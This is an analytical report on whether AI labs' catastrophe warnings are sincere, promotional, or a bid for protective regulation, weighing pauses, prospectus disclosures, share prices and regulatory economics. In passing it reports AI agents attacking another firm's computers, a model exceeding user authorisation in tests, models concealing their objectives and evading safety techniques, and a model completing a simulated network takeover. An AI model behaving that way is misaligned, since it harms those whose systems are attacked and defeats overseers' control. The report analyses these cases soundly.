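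Both pauses interrupted expensive work. But almost any company would stop an AI system that had just broken into another firm's computers, if only because a second attack would be harder to defend in court. By September a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach had added to the pressure. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's management thought its controls had failed, but weaker evidence that it expects a catastrophe, because a management worried only about lawsuits and lost customers would have done about the same.

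OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This probably cost more than the pauses, since the company withheld a nearly finished product over a fault that outsiders had not seen. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and customers who gave it access to their files would have complained.

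Meanwhile, GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated after the model's launch and that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). By the time Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's prospectus, he was expecting a version 6.2, which suggests that the shelved release set the series back by one version rather than ending it.

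### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a sequel to his September essay, announcing two steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The company had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but had put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

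Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He also said that no security incident caused the delay and that he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January. If so, Anthropic had more choice than OpenAI had after Hugging Face.

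Anthropic spent the six-week delay improving the model's alignment and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. A firm that cared only about profit might also spend six weeks securing its weights, since they are among the most valuable things it owns. The delay is therefore consistent with both a fear of catastrophe and ordinary prudence about theft.

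Customers could still buy new Anthropic models in the meantime. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If the lost time hurts sales, it will do so when the next generation arrives late. Anthropic had also paused the general release of newer frontier models until it could improve the filters that block misuse, and that pause is more likely to have reduced sales immediately.

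Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can see when training starts. In its prospectus of 26 October, though, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement there would have exposed it to lawsuits, so the blog's author accepts that some delay took place. But the earlier disclosure also means that Anthropic gave up less by making the November announcement, because it had already told the public, including prospective shareholders who had not yet invested, that it might fall behind.

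Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The rise added about $3.5 billion to the value of Amodei's holding. The essay doesn't account for all of the rise, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day and funds that track them had to buy. Investors clearly didn't treat the six-week delay as a disaster, but we can't tell from the price whether they treated it as a small loss.

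The 14-day rule is a much smaller sacrifice than the delay. Anthropic can still use the new model at once for safety and security research, and its other researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new one would make their work 10% faster, they would lose about a day and a half of progress by waiting two weeks. Amodei recommends that governments require 60 to 90 days, which at the same rate would mean losing six to nine days. He calls the shorter period a first step and says that Anthropic may lengthen it. The gap suggests that he doesn't want his company to bear the full burden alone.

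In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and elsewhere he has cited the months for which it held back Claude Mythos. He also writes in the essay that many recruits joined the company because of some responsible practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes respond in the same way. Researchers able to build frontier models are scarce, so a reputation for caution has commercial value that partly offsets these sacrifices.

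A smaller, less public example dates from February 2025. Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion when its safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on Bloomberg reporting. After almost a week, the team decided the model was less capable than it had feared, and the company released it slightly late. Mowshowitz, reviewing the November essay, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests and sometimes does not. He adds that the labs have given their embedded evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

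### The prospectus and the law of disclosure

Anthropic's prospectus, which warns of catastrophic or existential risks, is the hardest case to judge. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Disclosing these risks appears to go against the company's interest, but it also helps protect the company from legal liability for omitting them.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstates an important fact or omits a required one. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The Supreme Court, in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), called the company's liability "virtually absolute". Directors and the executives who sign the filing can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. Buyers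 can recover no more than the offering price, which for Anthropic's sale comes to about $81 billion in total.

Disclosing a risk protects a company from claims that it hid the danger and makes its optimistic forecasts legally safer. When the developers of Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino sold bonds in 1988, they wrote that they believed its income would cover the debt. It did not, and bondholders sued. A federal appeals court threw out the case in 1993 because the prospectus had warned of that risk in detail. Congress gave forecasts further protection in 1995 but excluded companies selling shares to the public for the first time, so a newcomer like Anthropic has even more reason to warn in detail.

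The judges in the casino case also said that vaguely stating that investments carry risk would usually not be enough. That gives companies a reason to write specific warnings, and Anthropic did. Nolan quotes its warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe. Anthropic also wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment.

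Some of these statements deserve more credit than others. A company that understates a danger in its prospectus can face an enormous claim if the danger appears. If it overstates the danger, its shareholders will have paid less for their shares and have little reason to sue. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to list many possible disasters, even those their managers think remote. An admission about what has already happened is more informative. Courts have let investors sue companies for describing a problem as a future possibility after it had occurred, including Alphabet, Google's parent, which had already found a security fault in its social network. If Anthropic's models are now better at concealing their objectives, its lawyers had good reason to insist on describing this as a current problem rather than a future risk.

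Anthropic could hardly have left out the risk of extinction. Its chief executive, Amodei, had already given a probability for it in public, and any shareholder with a grievance could have quoted him. Any harm the warning did to the company mostly came when Amodei first made it. Mentioning the risk protects Anthropic only against shareholders, not against people whom an AI system has injured.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in its filing. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates its own willingness to pay for safety. The company's other statements support him on tone. It acknowledges in the filing that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization", which is mild wording given that its chief executive puts the chance of disaster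 at up to 25% and its head of alignment science says that there is no plan. Mowshowitz is less persuasive on detail, because the passages about concealment and declining measurement are alarming when read closely.

If Mowshowitz is right, the prospectus's mild tone is modest evidence that somebody at Anthropic thought alarm could put investors off. A management that expected talk of extinction to raise the share price would have had good reason to emphasize it to investors, but the prospectus was milder than what Anthropic's own staff had said on social media. The evidence is only modest because lawyers tone down every prospectus, and publishing a probability of extinction would have led to awkward questions about how the company had calculated it.

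### Political costs and the share sale

The government penalized Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic objected to their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

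In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by agreeing to the military's terms, and a firm with no convictions about these uses would probably have done so. Its refusal is therefore better evidence of sincerity than most of its essays are, but that sincerity concerns what governments might do with AI and lends little support to the claim that AI could escape human control.

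The strongest reason to doubt that the warnings hurt Anthropic is the success of its share sale. It sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, a record. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.27 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or $1.75 trillion fully diluted. They later fell below the offer price but recovered.

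In early October, some investors thought the company might be worth $2 trillion. Investors lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and again after the Nasdaq 100 index fell by 6.4% on 5 November, according to The Paypers. Neither cut was obviously connected to talk of catastrophe.

Nobody can know what price Anthropic would have fetched if it had issued no warnings. But demand was six times supply, so any loss from the warnings was too small to endanger the sale, and a management that knew its investors could have foreseen this. Other factors, such as revenue growth, also affect a share price much more than alarm does. The sale therefore shows that Anthropic could afford its warnings, which makes them weaker signals than Kokotajlo's refusal, but it does not show that the warnings helped.

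The verdicts in the table concern only sincerity. "Strong" means that a person or company without the belief would probably not have acted the same way, and "weak" means that they easily might have.

| Speaker and act | Cost | Offsetting gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo refuses to sign, 2024 | Expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth; kept it | Freedom to criticise; later an audience and funding, neither assured | Strong |
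| Coxon resigns, 2026 | Unvested Anthropic shares of unknown value, and a well-paid career | Fame and allies among campaigners; kept OpenAI shares | Moderate to strong |
| Hubinger warns and stays, 2026 | Admitted that his own field of work lacked a plan | Kept his job; close to his employer's view on the odds | Moderate for the admission, weak for the probability |
| Staff sign "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Little, since employers endorsed it | Approval from colleagues and employers | Weak |
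| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Weeks of lost work | Less legal exposure after real incidents; GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale | Weak on catastrophe, strong on failed controls |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Sales of a nearly finished model | Avoided selling an unreliable product | Moderate |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, 2026 | At least six weeks of a lead measured in months | Safer weights, reputation, easier recruitment | Moderate |
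| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait, 2026 | Perhaps a day or two of progress per model | Support for its proposal that rivals wait longer | Weak |
| Anthropic warns in its prospectus, October 2026 | Possible loss of buyers, though demand was six times supply | Protection from shareholder lawsuits | Weak for the list of dangers, moderate for admissions of fact |
| Anthropic refuses military terms, 2026 | Federal business, a security designation and a long lawsuit | Goodwill among staff and some customers | Strong on misuse by governments, weak on loss of control |

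## Warnings as advertising for a powerful product

The success of Anthropic's share sale suggests that the company could afford its warnings. On the hype reading, the warnings also helped to sell the shares. That argument has four premises, although its supporters seldom set them out separately:

1. A warning of catastrophe makes people think that a lab's models are more capable than they would otherwise have thought.
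2. People who think so invest more in the lab, buy more from it or are keener to work there.
3. The lab gains more in this way than it loses through frightened customers, stricter regulation and lawsuits.
4. The lab's leaders know this, or else investors and customers reward those who warn, whatever their reasons.

A warning can impress investors and still harm the lab if the regulation it provokes costs more than the extra investment brings in. If nobody at the lab knows about the advertising effect or is rewarded for it, the effect is a lucky accident, and a listener can't infer from it why labs warn.

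### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, to mean "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His complaint was mostly about academics and journalists. For example, a social media company might boast that it can steer what people buy and believe. A critic who accepts the boast without checking whether the company's methods work, and calls it sinister, gives the company free advertising. Such a critic has nothing to sell and may sincerely want to hurt the company.

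Later writers applied the term "criti-hype" to the companies. Vice's *cyber big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all*, a podcast page about Vinsel's essay, described predictions of ruin as what "people tell you when they're selling something". By October 2026, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defined criti-hype as the use of exaggerated self-criticism to promote the power of technology. This is a more serious charge than Vinsel's, and it needs evidence about the companies' motives. Jones mainly offers a list of failed predictions, but the ones he dates are promises. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. These promises show that technology executives exaggerate what they can achieve, which is some reason to distrust their forecasts,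 but they are not examples of invented dangers.

The linguist Emily Bender's argument in *“AI safety” is AI hype* (2024) is closer to Vinsel's. She was criticising a *TIME* article about a US government-commissioned report on extinction-level threats. In her view, people who fear AI and people who celebrate it use nearly the same rhetoric, because both talk about the technology and ignore the people who build it, sell it and suffer from it. She noted that some people had signed both the 2023 letter asking for a pause and a 2024 letter, backed by OpenAI, Google and others, about building AI for a better future.

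Bender's example doesn't fit the charge of advertising very well. The report, written by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, recommended that Congress make it illegal to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power, and a lab would be unlikely to choose that as publicity. Bender also argued that fear of losing control rests on a belief that language models are about to become conscious. Some people may reason that way, but the fear doesn't require that belief. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two years later, METR could investigate what the agents had done without deciding whether they were conscious.

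Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought the argument to a much larger audience. Marx (2026) wrote in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue agents and civilisational disaster generate press coverage and impress potential investors. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who predict extinction are really telling people that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. But he did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argued that the industry had promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it had come to believe the myth itself.

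Seymour also objects that a language model has no goals of its own. In his account, researchers speak of its "goals" because this helps them predict what it will do, and people who warn of catastrophe then treat those goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. This is a fair complaint about some long chains of speculation, but it matters less when the behaviour has already occurred. If an agent keeps attacking computers that nobody told it to attack, the computers' owners suffer the same losses whether the agent has a goal or only a regular pattern of output.

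Bender and several others also claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as the theft of creative work. El Louadi repeats this claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), citing Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, but does not test it. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophe and others headlines about AI's immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence against the claim as far as public opinion goes. But Bender is mainly concerned that policymakers, who have limited time, may neglect one problem while they deal with another,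 which the experiments did not measure.

### Which warnings make a product look good

Serazio expresses the inference from danger to capability as a joke: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Whether a customer should reason this way depends on the warning.

A warning that a model could be misused usually describes something the model can do well. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model could find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, it was also describing work that security departments pay for. Predictions of job losses are an even better advertisement, although they fall outside this report's definition of catastrophe. In January 2026 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which an employer may hear as a promise of lower wage costs.

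A warning about loss of control is much less flattering to the product. An agent that ignores its instructions is a poor choice for handling email, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for roughly this reason. Warnings of extinction mostly concern systems that do not exist yet, so customers learn little from them about what this year's model can do. Such warnings may still persuade an investor that the whole industry matters enormously.

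A warning might also help to sell a product by making the company seem honest. *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a Straits Times column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion, cites research going back to the 1940s which found that people are more persuasive if they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. Customers may therefore put more trust in the promises of a company that admits to a danger. This effect should be largest for admissions that embarrass the speaker, such as "our model broke into another company's computers", and smaller for "our model is too powerful", which barely admits a weakness. So if Olson is right about the mechanism, it works best for the warnings that are also most damaging to the company.

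Olson says that selling through fear has "worked brilliantly", but her column includes no sales figures. She cites a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States and Europe, published in March 2026, in which 90% of businesses reported that AI had not affected their employment over three years. Executives may have liked the prediction about jobs, but few had acted on it by then.

The labs' paid advertising has a different tone. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. He describes advertisements in which AI organises a book club or helps write a child's fan letter. If marketing departments thought fear attracted ordinary consumers, one would expect them to use it in these expensive commercials. The commercials are weaker evidence of what attracts investors, who do not choose shares by watching television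 advertisements and want to know how large the market could become.

### True and promotional at once

In his resignation post, Coxon said that the fears of people who build AI were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", because the risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share sale. He is right, and his point makes both sides' positions harder to defend.

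A company that sells flood barriers profits when people fear floods, so it will probably warn of floods whether or not one is likely. A householder who learns about the profit has learned something about how often the company will warn without cause, but nothing about the risk of a flood. Critics of AI labs therefore cannot show that a danger is unreal by showing that warning about it is good for business. A warning about a real danger can also be advertising, so the labs' defenders cannot refute that charge by showing that the danger is real.

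An advertising motive can make a warning almost worthless as evidence, as it did for the listener in the earlier example whose estimate rose only from 10% to 13%. But the motive is not a reason to think the danger is less likely than it seemed before the warning.

Serazio also says that the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether the speakers intend it or not. That protects his argument from the objection that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but makes it harder to test. If every warning counts as advertising, whether true or false, honest or cynical, then calling one an advertisement does not help anyone tell which kind it is. His argument then implies only that investors or customers who hear a warning should value the company more highly than similar people who do not.

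A market can also reward alarm without anyone planning it. Suppose a hundred people want to start AI companies and honestly disagree about how powerful the technology will become. If investors prefer founders who expect it to transform or destroy the world, such people will run most of the large labs after a few years, even though none of them has lied. Agreement among lab leaders would then be weaker evidence that they are right, because investors helped choose leaders with those opinions.

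OpenAI's early history offers some support for the view that warnings work as advertising. Seymour, drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, recalls in Jacobin that Musk, one of OpenAI's first funders, was already saying that AI could make humanity extinct. OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of what Google might do with DeepMind, which it had recently bought. So alarm brought in money. But OpenAI was then a non-profit, and Musk's donations did not buy him a share of a powerful product. He was funding what he hoped would be a more careful developer. Amodei's remark that recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices suggests that alarm still attracts staff in a similar way. A lab can benefit from this even if nobody overestimates its models' capabilities.

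### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Twice, a lab has attracted wide attention by saying that a model was too dangerous to release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue any text a user gave it. The company published a small version but withheld the full one because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Olson writes in The Straits Times that nothing happened except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

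The timing is consistent with the view that the warning was hype. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. But OpenAI had no product to sell until 2020, and Microsoft had other reasons to invest, including OpenAI's agreement to use its cloud service. Withholding the model had limited effect because two computer science graduates of Brown University built their own version and released it in August 2019.

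The absence of harm doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere. If a company takes precautions whenever it sees a 10% chance of serious misuse, nine out of ten precautions will look unnecessary afterwards. People have since used much stronger language models for fraud and propaganda, the kind of misuse OpenAI warned about, though it was wrong, or at least early, about this model. Still, a forecaster who is wrong in a prominent case should expect more scepticism the next time.

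That next time came in April 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, which attackers might use to shut computers down or take control of them. Anthropic limited access to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, and started Project Glasswing to help technology firms secure their software before any wider release. Olson noted that Anthropic had presented all this with a slick video while preparing to sell shares. She also thought that outsiders could hardly judge the warning without insight into the model.

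Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". He and Amodei had both been involved in the staged release of GPT-2. Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's paper on the model, and Altman became the company's chief executive in March 2019, during the release. In 2023, Altman himself told the public that "we face existential risk". By the tests this report applies to warnings, his accusation deserves no extra credit, because he risked little by making it and, as a competitor, he gains if customers think Mythos is overrated. He may still be right, but the accusation alone is weak evidence.

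Better evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and has no product to sell. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

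With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If both versions were equally good, a difference of three or more successes could occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so these two results alone do not establish that the newer version was better. But a single full completion is enough to show that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, at least in a simulation.

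The institute's tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually skilled at attacking computer systems, but they are much weaker evidence that the model could cause a catastrophe. The simulated network had no staff trying to expel the intruder, so the tests don't show how the model would fare against a well-defended company. They also don't show how much damage a successful attacker would do, or whether defenders could use the same skill to repair their software first. A model could pass every such test without ever causing a billion dollars' worth of damage, let alone endangering humanity.

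Anthropic's announcement probably did make Mythos look more powerful, as the hype reading predicts, but the results indicate that it did so largely by telling the truth. Critics can still fairly complain that Anthropic presented a real capability in the way that suited it best. By November it was selling Mythos-class models to customers. This resembles the later history of GPT-2, and the original decision to restrict access is hard to judge for the same reason. If no disaster follows, that outcome will fit both the critics' claim that the restriction was theatre and Anthropic's claim that it gave companies time to repair their software.

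### Share prices after a warning

The hype reading implies that investors should value AI companies more highly after a warning, which share prices can help test. The record so far is mixed. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq index fell by 1% on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. But Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, and a slowdown could hurt its suppliers even if investors thought more highly of Anthropic itself. The fall was also small for that autumn. Digital Journal's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq lost 5.28% on 20 November.

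Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay on pacing. The rise looks like much better evidence for the hype reading, but its cause is uncertain. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site, names the essay as the trigger but concedes that nobody can prove this, since the shares had already been recovering for three days. They had gained 10.98% on the previous trading day without any essay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), and the whole Nasdaq rose 1.45% on the 30th.

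Besides the purchases by index funds, the good news about Anthropic included a GF Securities analyst's estimate that its annualised revenue could reach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated alert, listed that estimate as positive news and the delay in training the next model as negative. An alert from earlier that day, MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, rated the delay as neutral because it might postpone a new product but also increase trust in the company. These automated ratings are weak evidence of what investors thought, but they illustrate how one announcement can push a price in both directions.

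Amodei's essay also moved the shares of companies that had nothing to do with safety. He wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software, as far as possible, with programs it built using AI. Six large American software companies lost almost $12 billion in value that day, although the Nasdaq 100 rose by 1.29%, according to *Autodesk Aktie* (2026). Autodesk, which makes design software, fell by 4.1%. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, fell by almost 5% in early trading but recovered about half of that by the close. *Workday Aktie* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not named any supplier and that Workday had not reported losing any customers.

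This shows how much money a lab leader's words can move. But the sentence that frightened the software companies' investors was about what AI can build. It supports the premise that money follows perceived capability, and suggests that a lab can create that perception by talking about ordinary business, without mentioning catastrophe.

Even in this case, the essay was not the only influence. A second *Workday Aktie* article (2026), published the following day, mentions Workday's weak recent results and an expected rise in interest rates. CNA's *Salesforce tumbles on gloomy outlook, drags down software stocks* reports that Workday, Autodesk and Intuit all fell by more than 5% on 3 December after Salesforce published a disappointing revenue forecast. Workday and Autodesk fell more after this routine forecast from a competitor than after Amodei's essay.

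Economists try to separate such influences with an event study. They use past prices to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, subtract the expected movement from the actual one on the day of the event, and check whether the remainder is larger than the share's usual daily fluctuations. If Anthropic's shares normally moved in step with the Nasdaq, the remainder on 30 November would be about 14 percentage points. But researchers usually need months of earlier prices to estimate a share's normal movement, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, ranging from $73.85 to $115.10.

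Even with perfect data, an event study could not separate the effects of the delay Amodei announced, the law he proposed and the software policy he described, because all three appeared in the same essay. Prices also respond only to new information, and investors had known for years that Amodei thought AI might be catastrophic. If his earlier warnings had greatly increased what they would pay for Anthropic, the price would already reflect that, and another warning might have no visible effect. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give professional investors the same description of a lab, include a warning in only some copies, and compare what each group would pay.

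Customers don't need to rely on a lab's warnings as much as investors do, because they can try a model and stop paying if it disappoints them. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous 12 months, according to MarketBeat. A frightening headline might lead a company to try Claude, but the company would not keep spending that much if the model did its work badly. Investors are betting on models that nobody can try yet, so they have to rely more on what the lab tells them. The view that warnings serve as advertising is therefore more plausible for Anthropic's share price than for its sales.

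### Silence among large companies

Large companies would often talk about the dangers of AI if doing so were generally good for business, but most appear not to. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. The sample was the 100 largest companies in the world by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge none of these risks, with a margin of error of eight percentage points. Even among the top 100, 32% acknowledged none.

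| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it | Estimated share of the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Competition at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% |

Most of these companies use AI and do not sell it, so they would gain nothing by making it look powerful. The top 100 includes 13 developers of general-purpose models, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, and they are a better test. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and only two acknowledged misalignment. Companies that chose risks for their advertising value would probably have acknowledged misalignment more often, because a model that pursues its own aims sounds more powerful than a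 biased one, which just looks faulty.

Saeri and colleagues chose companies that had listed shares in December 2025, so their study leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which is an important gap. They also relied on annual reports and similar documents, in which companies tend to be more cautious than executives are in essays and interviews. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, was milder than its staff's posts.

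*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched the annual filings of more than 7,000 American companies and found that 43% mentioned AI among their risks for 2024, up from 4% for 2020. This does not necessarily conflict with the previous count, because the paper counted any mention of AI in the risk section. The most common concerns were lawsuits and competitors, and a company's concern about a competitor's AI is not a warning to the public. The paper also cites earlier research which found that companies under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators pressured them.

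The labs that warn loudly without being legally required to are therefore unusual. They may believe what they say, or they may be unusual in selling the power they warn about. Other companies' silence doesn't show which explanation is right, but it makes it unlikely that warnings are easy publicity for any business connected with AI, since so few other model developers have sought publicity by warning of misalignment.

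Public opinion gives those developers a good reason to limit their warnings. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Serazio calls AI deeply unpopular and argues that companies must work hard to win acceptance for it. If so, telling the public that AI may kill them seems counterproductive. The survey cannot show how much of the concern comes from the labs' warnings, because people also worry about their jobs and about losing human skills and relationships. But voters who distrust AI are more likely to support strict laws and to oppose the new data centres that every lab needs.

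These costs arrive slowly and fall on the whole industry, while any extra investment arrives quickly and goes to the lab that attracted it. A single lab could therefore profit from warnings that leave the industry worse off. This makes the third premise more plausible for a lab about to sell shares than for an established company such as Alphabet, which already has plenty of money and a large, profitable business to protect from regulators.

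## Warnings as a bid for rules that rivals cannot meet

On the moat reading, labs warn of catastrophe because they want strict regulation, which on the hype reading is an unwanted result of frightening people. A lab might want rules that cost it money to follow because, as economists have long known, a rule can burden a whole industry and still leave some of its companies better off.

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that it mostly benefits them. A government can force people to do things, which no company can. Stigler thought an industry might use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Companies often prefer keeping competitors out to taking cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics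 Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938.

Stigler's account of trucking shows how a safety rule can serve a competitor. In the early 1930s railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited how heavy a truck could be. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Serving a second station doesn't make a truck do more damage to the road, so only protecting the railways explains the difference. But Stigler also found that, across all the states, those with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if legislators cared about damage to the roads.

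An anniversary essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler overclaimed when he wrote that regulation serves the industry "as a rule". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that regulation may improve health or safety on balance and still burden small firms most. Large drug companies can afford the trials that regulators demand more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller American banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banking safer. If Peltzman is right, a law could reduce a real danger from AI and also protect Anthropic from competition.

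### When a burden pays for itself

A large company that tries to ruin its rivals by cutting prices loses money first and may never get it back. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that it can do better by increasing its rivals' costs. The rivals then sell less, and the large company can immediately raise its price or market share, even if nobody goes out of business. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the large company almost nothing.

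The tactic is profitable if the rule raises the price the leader can charge for its current output by more than it raises the leader's average cost. Suppose a leading lab charges $10 for a unit of AI work that costs $7 to supply, and a new rule adds 20 cents to its costs and $2 to its rivals'. If the market price rises to $11, the lab's profit per unit goes from $3 to $3.80. But if customers can easily switch to a supplier the rule doesn't cover, such as a free model from another country, the price may rise by only 10 cents, and the lab's profit per unit would fall from $3 to $2.90.

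That example assumes that costs rise with every sale, but an audit costs roughly the same however much a company sells. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, showed that a company can gain from raising fixed costs for everyone, itself included, but only if a competitor leaves the market or stays out of it.

In a textbook market, two identical companies each earn $16 million before fixed costs, while one company alone would earn $36 million. With fixed costs of $10 million, each makes a profit of $6 million. If a new rule adds $4 million to those costs, both companies stay and each makes $2 million. If it adds $7 million, only one can survive, and the survivor makes $19 million. So a lab that wants audits to shield it from competition needs them to be expensive enough to force a rival out, and it has to be confident that it will be the one to survive.

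### What a compliance cost does to companies of different sizes

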